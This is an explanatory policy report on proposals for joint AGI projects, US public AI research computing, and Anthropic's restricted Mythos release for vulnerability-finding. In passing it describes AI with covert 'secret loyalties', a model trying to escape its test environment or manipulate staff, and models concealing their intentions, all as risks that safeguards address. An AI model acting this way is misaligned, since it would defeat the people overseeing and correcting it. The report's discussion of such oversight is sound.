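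Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a project owned by the United States alone. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90–0.92. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's population lives in the United States. This comparison does not cover projects that reserve equity for poor countries, as MacAskill's does.

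Wide ownership would also not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share has one vote and each special share has 1,000. If one share in a hundred were special, the owners of those shares would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally distribute the votes widely too, but the current owners would have good reason to keep the special shares.

The model's biggest advantage is that it could start without a treaty, under company law that investors already understand. Bostrom acknowledges that other governments might prefer an Intelsat-style project, partly because a US company would pay most of its taxes in the United States. Such a project might also seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation. He adds that no version of joint ownership prevents competition by itself. If countries became willing to close their own projects in favour of an international one,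 they might also do so for a company in which they owned shares.

### Would one project end the race?

The central argument for merging is the one Aschenbrenner made for a national project, that a single project with a long lead could take care that competing developers can't take without falling behind. It could also put all the best safety researchers to work on the same system.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this argument in the most detail. It agrees that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies. But regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition has some benefits for safety. Companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

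The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power might give the West a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal Western models. Bureaucracy might use up much of the lead, and leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. The formal models of racing covered in a later section depend heavily on assumptions like these.

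It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects. Forethought thinks a merger would make theft harder, but is unsure whether this would outweigh thieves' greater effort.

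A merger would therefore do the most good if nobody outside it were close behind, because the project could then pause. If a rival were only a few months behind, the members would still be in a race, even though they had given up competition among themselves. MacAskill's invitation to China and MAGIC's worldwide ban are both meant to solve this problem, but they also make agreement much harder to reach.

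### The concentration of power

If several companies build similar models, customers can switch between them and experts at one company can question another's claims. A merger would remove most of these outside checks. Companies could still train smaller models under MacAskill's plan, but nobody outside the project would have a system as powerful as its best one. Forethought warns that a merger would make it easier to build an AI with "secret loyalties", meaning one that covertly serves a particular person or group, because fewer independent experts could discover them.

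The project would also have less reason to sell its best models at a reasonable price. Competing companies release products quickly because they would otherwise lose customers. A monopoly could keep its most powerful systems for its own use, leaving everyone else relatively weaker. If the project worked closely with the US government, fewer independent institutions would be able to resist either of them.

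Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. MacAskill's voting rules would then matter to everyone, including people in countries that had never joined. He would divide half of the reserved equity equally among countries in good standing. If there were 180 of them, each would get less than 0.03% of the project from that half.

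MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. This is a good argument for including allies in any government project, but a weaker one for having a single project at all. The 2024 note concluded, very tentatively, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. MacAskill has become more hesitant about his plan since first drafting it. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will not improve itself so explosively, and that companies will make it safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

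Much of the disagreement is about which is more likely, dictatorship or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Forethought's researchers put the chance of such a catastrophe below 10%, lower than many people who worry about it do. Someone who put the chance at 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for more time to work on safety.

### Proposed safeguards

One way to limit a single project is to let it train and test models but not sell them. Forethought suggests that it could share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Governments could also restrict the project's lobbying and require it to publish what its models can do. These rules would preserve some competition, but the project's leaders might ignore them once they had enough power. Forethought considers competition the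 stronger protection because competing companies are harder to abolish than rules.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed seven safeguards for a project run by the US government:

- Technical teams would report dangerous abilities to the leadership, and anyone could object anonymously through a representative. A panel would have to try to resolve the objection.
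- Any technical employee could halt a training run. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the project from training or using a model.
- One team would check that staff followed the safety rules, and a separate one would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics division would follow other countries' progress and plan for crises, including theft of the weights and an attempt to seize power from inside.
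- A separate project, with looser security, would develop ways to verify international agreements.
- The board would set limits on how far AI could take over the research.

The power to halt training is the most distinctive of these. Toyota lets any production-line worker stop the line, and Hastings-Woodhouse would apply the same principle to AI. An employee who saw a model trying to escape its test environment would contact a designated colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have to justify the pause within an hour, and the board would have the final say. A saboteur could abuse this, but would delay the work only briefly unless senior staff agreed with the pause.

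Before training could continue, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. A supermajority would have to accept it. This is stricter than asking critics to prove that a model is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. Pausing would test whether the project's leaders were willing to fall behind a rival.

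These safeguards would probably help to prevent accidents, but they would do less to stop leaders who wanted to misuse the project. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the report's scope, and suggests appointing the board in the same way as two nuclear safety bodies whose members the president nominates. The board could judge whether an AI model was technically safe, but not how the government should use it, so the owners could still use a model that passed every test to spy on their political opponents.

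A jointly owned project would have to adapt the plan. If the board's authority came only from Congress, the other members would have no legal way to defend it when Congress changed its mind. The treaty would need to give them a say in choosing the board and let their own inspectors into the laboratory. These inspectors would not work for the project's leaders, but admitting them would give more people access to the secrets. The Manhattan Project's scientists could object internally but had nobody outside to appeal to, which is a reason to accept some of that risk.

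### Agreements between separate projects

The leading companies are considering ways to cooperate without merging. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to go further and agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase.

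If such an agreement held, the companies could slow down together and still check one another's work. It would also avoid having to decide who should own a monopoly. But a company that secretly broke the limit could gain a large advantage, so the others would need a way to inspect its data centres and unreleased models. The companies might also need governments' permission to cooperate, because competition law has no general exception for safety.

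Governments have so far agreed to much less than joint ownership. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use AI to speed up science and give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

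## Public computing for researchers: the US National AI Research Resource and the Genesis Mission

University scientists can study AI without owning part of an AGI project, but they need powerful computers and, for some questions, models that companies keep private. Two US government programmes try to help. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and software. The Genesis Mission connects the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories with universities and AI companies, and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. NAIRR mostly follows the sharing approach, while Genesis also shares a lot, but with people the government has vetted.

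### How universities fell behind

Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. The main reason is cost. The European blueprint described earlier set aside €13 billion for 200,000 superchips, or €65,000 each, excluding the cost of housing, connecting and powering them. A well-funded university department might buy a few dozen, enough to study existing models and train small ones but far too few to train a frontier model.

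This mattered less while companies published their methods. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and academics could build on it immediately. Companies have since become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince more colleagues before they could publish. DeepMind said the changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. Open-weight models are estimated to trail the best public models by less than six months, so by the time a delayed paper appears, its methods may no longer be the best available.

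Meta had been one of the most open of the large companies, mainly because of FAIR, its fundamental research unit. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its next large models. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company.

DeepMind was reportedly protecting its lead over competitors, and Meta was moving resources towards its products. Neither change had much to do with dangerous capabilities. Academics lose access to the research whether a company withholds it for safety or for profit, and they can't easily tell from outside which reason applies.

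### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR owns very little of what it provides; government agencies, universities and companies contribute computing time, data, models, software and training. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported that 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners backed it in 2025. The companies include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026).

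NAIRR is for the American research and education community, so where applicants work or study matters most. Successful applicants receive computer time or credit for a service rather than a research grant. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post by a company that sells help with grant applications, describes a monthly cycle for allotting resources, separate from NSF's grant competitions. This should suit researchers who have a salary and an idea but lack computing power, though it won't help anyone who needs money to hire staff.

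The awards can be small. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* gives the example of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and received 5,000 hours on a supercomputer in Texas. The 200,000 superchips in the European blueprint would complete 5,000 hours of work in 90 seconds. The machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of the scale on which companies operate. Small awards can still support useful work. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used a NAIRR machine to test the reliability and trustworthiness of compressed language models, which are cheaper to run than the originals.

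By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, up from more than 400 teams a year earlier. Granted AI considers this negligible compared with the number of researchers NSF funds, but impressive for a pilot with no dedicated operations staff.

#### Funding in 2026

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF kept it going and in September announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with a partner in Texas. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* that the centre will receive $35 million over five years. It will run a single national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that lend their machines.

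This comes to $7 million a year, which covers operations and coordination but not research, computers or other infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR now has a permanent staff, but it still depends on the resources its partners choose to lend. The task force that designed NAIRR had recommended $2.6 billion over six years. When NSF invited bids for the centre in 2025, Congress had still not authorised a full-scale version, despite bipartisan support, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

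NAIRR has too little computing power to train a frontier model. Granted AI gives its total capacity as about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 calculations a second. A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold governments have often used for extra scrutiny, would take all of NAIRR's machines 307 days at full speed. Real training runs usually reach less than half of the theoretical speed, so it would probably take about two years, and every other project would have to stop.

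### The order behind the Genesis Mission

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), an executive order signed on 24 November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The comparison has some historical basis, since several of the department's laboratories grew out of the wartime project and its secrecy. But the order's main purpose, getting more scientists to use AI, is closer to that of the Apollo program.

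The American Science and Security Platform, as the Genesis Mission order calls it, is meant to combine supercomputers, AI agents, models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories that carry out experiments. The government also wants to open up what the order describes as the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, built over decades with public money. Companies can't easily buy equivalent data, so the government can use access to it when bargaining with them.

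The Genesis Mission order requires the energy secretary to set up procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of anyone who wants to use the platform. The order does not define these standards or offer an appeal to people who fail them. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a rejected scientist could not sue under the order alone.

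The Genesis Mission's platform must follow existing rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The executive order does not make AI research secret from the moment it exists, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did for nuclear weapons research. But the platform combines public, commercially owned and government data, so officials have to decide who may see each dataset. An overcautious official could shut out researchers without classifying anything.

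The secretary must write standard agreements for outside partners, covering research, data use and model sharing. These partnerships should protect federal research and "maximize public benefit". The order does not require companies to reveal how their models work in return for access to government data.

The order leaves ownership to later policies on licences, trade secrets and inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI. The first big funding call, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), lets teams keep the rights to their inventions, but products based on them must be made mostly in the United States unless that is commercially unfeasible. The government can normally use and publish any data a project produces, but the department may agree to keep commercially valuable data private for up to five years, and sometimes longer. Companies keep the trade secrets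 they bring with them.

Oversight stays inside the executive branch. The order requires the secretary to report to the president each year on the platform's progress, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. The report need not include figures on misuse, security failures or researchers refused access, and the secretary need not publish it. Congress controls the budget and journalists can ask questions, but neither can easily check how the department vets its users.

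### What was running by late 2026

The Department of Energy set up a consortium for companies and other partners in February, and in March offered $293.76 million to research teams. By June it had received more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July it chose 278 teams from 342 institutions, so fewer than 6% of the proposals had succeeded by then. The total had reached 297 projects by October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

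Most of these are Phase I projects, in which a small team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves a piece of research. A few will go on to Phase II, for which the department expected to pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. Some awards are much bigger, and the largest in July was $60 million for nuclear energy.

The platform has arrived more slowly. The order gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version, and the department showed one after 240, at a summit in Washington on 22 July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration followed several delays and was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. Users sign in once with their institution's account and choose a frontier model through a "Model Access Gateway", so they do not have to negotiate a contract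 with each company. They can also use supercomputers, data from the laboratories and ready-made AI agents, or connect their own tools.

The laboratories are also developing their own services. Argonne National Laboratory launched one that lets researchers run several AI models at once without commercial cloud services. Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) lists eight other laboratories whose scientists can use it, including Los Alamos.

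#### The companies' contribution

In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, rather than cash, to the Genesis consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Credits probably cost the companies less to provide than their stated value.

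OpenAI had already published more detailed terms in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). It promised $4 million of access to its coding agent Codex for about 2,000 researchers, or $2,000 each. Researchers who spent $2.5 million on its models would receive up to $10 million of use. Selected laboratory staff would get specialised models for biology and cybersecurity, and "trusted" laboratory leaders would see some new models early. The last two offers apply the trusted-partner approach within a programme of wide access, and OpenAI helps decide whom to trust.

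Companies are also prominent in the research teams. Every Phase II team must include a company and a national laboratory, while a university is encouraged but optional. More companies than universities took part in the first 278 awards. Companies must pay at least 20% of their own research costs, and the department expected them to receive no more than about 20% of each project's budget. So the programme is not mainly a subsidy for AI companies, although it may bring them many future customers among scientists.

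#### Worries about money

Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, gave a headline figure of $5 billion, with several agencies contributing. Some of this money might otherwise have gone to ordinary science. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat who supports the mission, warned that it would be hurt by the administration's cuts to the Energy Department, including a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science in the 2026 budget. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

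Gil wants Congress to write the programme into law and spend more on research. A law would protect the programme better than an executive order, which a later president could revoke.

### One student, two applications

Suppose an Indian citizen studying for a doctorate at an American university wants to find out whether a frontier model that gives a false answer internally represents that answer as false. The student needs to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and producing a reply, because the model might give another false answer if asked. Ideally, the student would also change some of the activations and see what happens.

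| | NAIRR | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NSF's allocation process, plus the owner of any machine with its own rules | The Energy Department, which chooses the teams and vets the platform's users |
| Grounds | The research case and the computing it needs | Scientific merit, fit with a listed topic, the make-up of the team and security rules |
| Effect of nationality | The American university matters more than the passport | No citizenship rule for funding, but the student must pass vetting |
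| Publication | Open research, subject to any terms set by the model's owner | Expected, subject to export controls and possible protection of commercial data |
| What the student would get | Time to run an open-weight model | Use of a closed frontier model, and perhaps time to run an open one |

NAIRR is a better fit for the student than the Genesis Mission. Its goals include research on the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, and doctoral students already work on its projects. The student would probably need a supervisor's support and might face extra checks before using a machine at a national laboratory.

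Under Genesis, the student could not lead the project, because lead investigators need a permanent or indefinitely extendable job. A supervisor would have to apply with a partner from a company or a national laboratory. The student could join the team without being a US citizen or permanent resident, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). But the department bars anyone in a "malign" foreign talent recruitment programme, a category that includes some schemes in which a foreign government rewards researchers for passing on American work.

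The student's topic would be a bigger obstacle than their citizenship. Phase I teams have to show that AI speeds up science or energy research, and this student wants to study the AI itself. The closest topic is cybersecurity, which includes probing AI models for weaknesses but requires work on models dedicated to science. The supervisor could study a model that designs materials and hope that the findings also applied to general-purpose models. That might be good research, but it would not answer the original question.

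If the project won funding, the student could probably publish. The funding call accepts only work whose results may appear in scholarly journals, and papers must be free to read. The call also excludes projects involving restricted nuclear data. A company partner could still ask the department to protect some of the project's data, so the supervisor would need to settle this before signing.

A student at a university in India would find it harder to use either programme. NAIRR exists for American institutions. Genesis allows a foreign university to join an American team, but the application has to show that the university has skills or equipment that no American partner could offer, and few doctoral students could prove that.

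### Access to frontier models, or only to computing time

Genesis gives scientists access to frontier models, but only as users. Google Cloud offers the national laboratories its Gemini model through a service that Google controls. This is enough for most scientists, who want to study fusion or proteins rather than Gemini. A chemist can ask a model to plan an experiment and then check the plan in a laboratory. But a student who studies the model itself needs its activations, and a company's service normally returns only the answer, perhaps with some probabilities attached.

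NAIRR mainly gives people computing time. With an open-weight model, the student could look at every activation, which would be more useful for this project than a stronger model that only the company could inspect. But a large open model needs a lot of memory. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte. That requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus the extra memory an experiment needs. Five thousand chip-hours would last 16 days on 13 chips.

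So the student can use a frontier model or examine a model's internals, but neither programme routinely offers both. Studying open models is a reasonable substitute as long as they are only a few months behind frontier models and built in much the same way, but it is a poor way to check a company's claims about its own model. If Anthropic or OpenAI said that its latest system never concealed its intentions, a study of a different model would not show whether that was true.

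OpenAI has deployed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from the US nuclear weapons laboratories share. The company describes this as a tool for their research, not an invitation to examine the models. Still, the deployment suggests that a company will sometimes let its models run on a government machine if the security is good enough. The Department of Energy could ask for a similar arrangement in which approved outsiders study activations but cannot copy the weights. Security staff would check papers for information that would help a thief or an attacker, but could not block a paper because it embarrassed the company.

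Genesis would have to change quite a lot to do this. It would need a research topic on the safety of general-purpose models, a way for university teams to win the larger Phase II awards without a company partner, and published vetting rules with a way to appeal. Safety researchers also need permission to try to make a model misbehave, which a company's ordinary terms of use may forbid. The department's strongest leverage is its scientific data. It could offer companies better access to that data if they let researchers inspect their models, although companies that did not need the data could refuse.

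NAIRR already has the right research goals but lacks the money and the models. If it reserved computing for large allocations, perhaps thousands of chips for a few weeks at a time, academics could repeat companies' safety experiments on the biggest open models. NAIRR would have to buy or rent some of these chips itself. If Nvidia or Microsoft withdrew its contribution, NSF could not make up the loss from a budget of $7 million a year.

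Both programmes also rely on companies whose products a safety researcher might want to criticise. A team that depends on OpenAI's credits may hesitate to publish something OpenAI would dislike, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw them. Companies could pay into a common fund from which NSF or the department bought access, so that no company knew which researchers its money supported. They could also promise not to withdraw access because of a paper's conclusions. Even then, researchers could study only the models that companies agreed to share, because neither programme can demand access to unreleased ones.

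## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not sell it to the public. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, only organisations that Anthropic chose could use the model, and they were supposed to repair important software before attackers had a similar one. A private company was therefore applying the control approach without a law requiring it or an outside body running it.

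Unlike the Manhattan Project, which hid its own existence, Anthropic publicly announced Mythos. It published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and test results. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and it could often work out how to exploit them. Such flaws had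 lasted partly because few people had the skill to find them, and the model reduced the need for that skill.

Anthropic had no reliable way to let the public use Mythos for defence while preventing its use in attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

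In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published some independent evidence against that denial. It found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, though this is a somewhat different skill from finding flaws in code.

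### The partners and their terms

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all American. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run large cloud services, Nvidia and Broadcom design chips, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products. The others were Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

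Partners could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. They reached the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider, a form of structured access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

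Partners had only a weak duty to share. They would exchange information and good practice "to the extent they're able", which left each to decide what to reveal. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. The report gave mostly totals and a few examples, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

### What Mythos found

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

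Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model first lists possible flaws. One of six security firms that Anthropic hired then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a private report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers write and release a patch. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Some maintainers have asked for reports immediately, without the human check.

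Anthropic tracks this work on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early figures on reports and patches for a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
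| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted fewer fixes. He used the dashboard's ledger, which has an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the November count. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276 flaws, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported.

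The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and noticed that the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The dashboard's total had risen by 208 from the 421 that Garrity noted in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, roughly the same period. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

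Some of the unpatched flaws may not matter much. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had rejected 19 of the first 34 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as minor. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings its security firms reviewed were real, but most reports no longer go through that review. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without an independent check.

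### What the head start was worth

Early access helped most when the organisation that found a flaw could also fix it. Mozilla, for example, could patch Firefox as soon as Mythos found a flaw. Most of the partners' own fixes never appear in the ledger, as Cornelißen points out, so VulnCheck's count leaves out what may be the project's biggest benefit. The evidence for that benefit comes mainly from Anthropic and its partners.

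Companies could sometimes patch flaws without a restricted model. In May, Anthropic reported that companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on a model anyone could buy. That is over three times as many as maintainers are known to have patched after seven months of open-source reports. The flaws may have been easier, but the companies were also fixing their own code, and many could pay people to do it.

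Open-source projects often rely on volunteers. The projects took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic was also short of people. By November its security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. Some of the rest were already known, but others still had to be reported. Anthropic's original offer of $100 million in model use and $4 million in donations was badly matched to this problem, because maintainers needed time more than a longer list of flaws.

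Waiting to publish flaws became riskier as other people and models found the same ones. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it no longer believed a flaw would stay private for months. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. This warns users sooner and puts pressure on maintainers, but it also tells attackers about flaws that may still be unpatched.

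Anthropic had not always kept to the old 90-day deadline. In June, VulnCheck wrote that 168 findings were about to reach 90 days and that the next month would show how serious the company was. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue for publication and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the worst flaws in time, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

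By October the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. Defenders therefore had about six months before anyone could download a model with at least part of Mythos's ability. Large companies could do a lot in that time, but most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch when the six months ended.

### Who was left out

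#### Small software projects

The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. But most small projects first encountered Mythos through the reports it generated. Since late October, curl has required reports of minor and moderate flaws to be made publicly, because it was receiving so many from all sources.

Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that the service is for established, security-critical projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This restriction is sensible because an overwhelmed volunteer would gain nothing from more reports, but it leaves out the projects that most need help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos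 5 to more defenders* (2026) also promised $35 million, again in Claude credits, to help secure open-source software. Some of this will go to organisations that write patches, which is closer to what maintainers need.

#### Foreign governments and banks

None of the named launch partners was a government or a foreign bank. A foreign bank would benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers fixed flaws in their software, but it could not use Mythos to check its own payment system. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

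In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large countries and global suppliers. An attack on a bank that served everyone in Estonia would affect far fewer than 100 million people.

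#### Academics

No university was among the named partners. Universities and independent researchers can now apply to use Mythos for security work, but only as users. The doctoral student in the previous section, who wanted to read a model's activations, would still have to study an open-weight model.

### How access widened

Anthropic said on 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the model with safeguards that blocked a wide range of security work. The company had apparently settled for crude safeguards while it worked on precise ones. Axios reported that the blocks would also stop some legitimate requests.

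Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with safeguards in Fable that limit its help in risky areas. Anthropic therefore no longer restricts the model as a whole, only what customers can do with it. Far more people can use its other abilities as a result, but security depends on the safeguards working.

In August Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 inside security products. A hospital could receive an alert or a suggested patch from such a product without being able to ask the model for anything else. This seems a good compromise for organisations with no security researchers, although they have to rely on the product's designers to choose the tasks.

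The biggest change came in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing scheme for checking security professionals, as Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reported. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
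| Defense | Checking flaws, studying malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews new applications with the US government. Applicants in every tier must prove their identity and describe their work. Anthropic normally logs their use of the model to look for misuse. For Mythos 5.2, customers pay at least $8 for every million tokens they send and $40 for every million they get back, about a third of the original price.

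OpenAI has its own cyber-defence programme, Daybreak. Axios reported in June that OpenAI was already using a similar two-tier system, in which it vetted researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. Having two gatekeepers helps defenders whom one company has wrongly refused, but it also gives attackers a second chance to gain access, so the protection depends on the company with the weaker checks.

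### How outsiders check a restricted model

Independent researchers normally test a company's claims by using its product. They could not do this with Mythos Preview, so the public had to rely on the partners, the security firms Anthropic was paying, and government testers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has had an agreement with Anthropic since August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute. It also signed a similar agreement with OpenAI. The agreements were meant to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and to support joint research on risks. The institute said it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. It has also published some results, including a joint report with its British counterpart on an Anthropic model in late 2024.

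The UK AI Security Institute also tests models with the companies' cooperation. It said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. When the institute reported that Mythos had completed both simulated attacks, the public learned from someone other than Anthropic roughly how capable the model was, without learning how to carry out the attacks.

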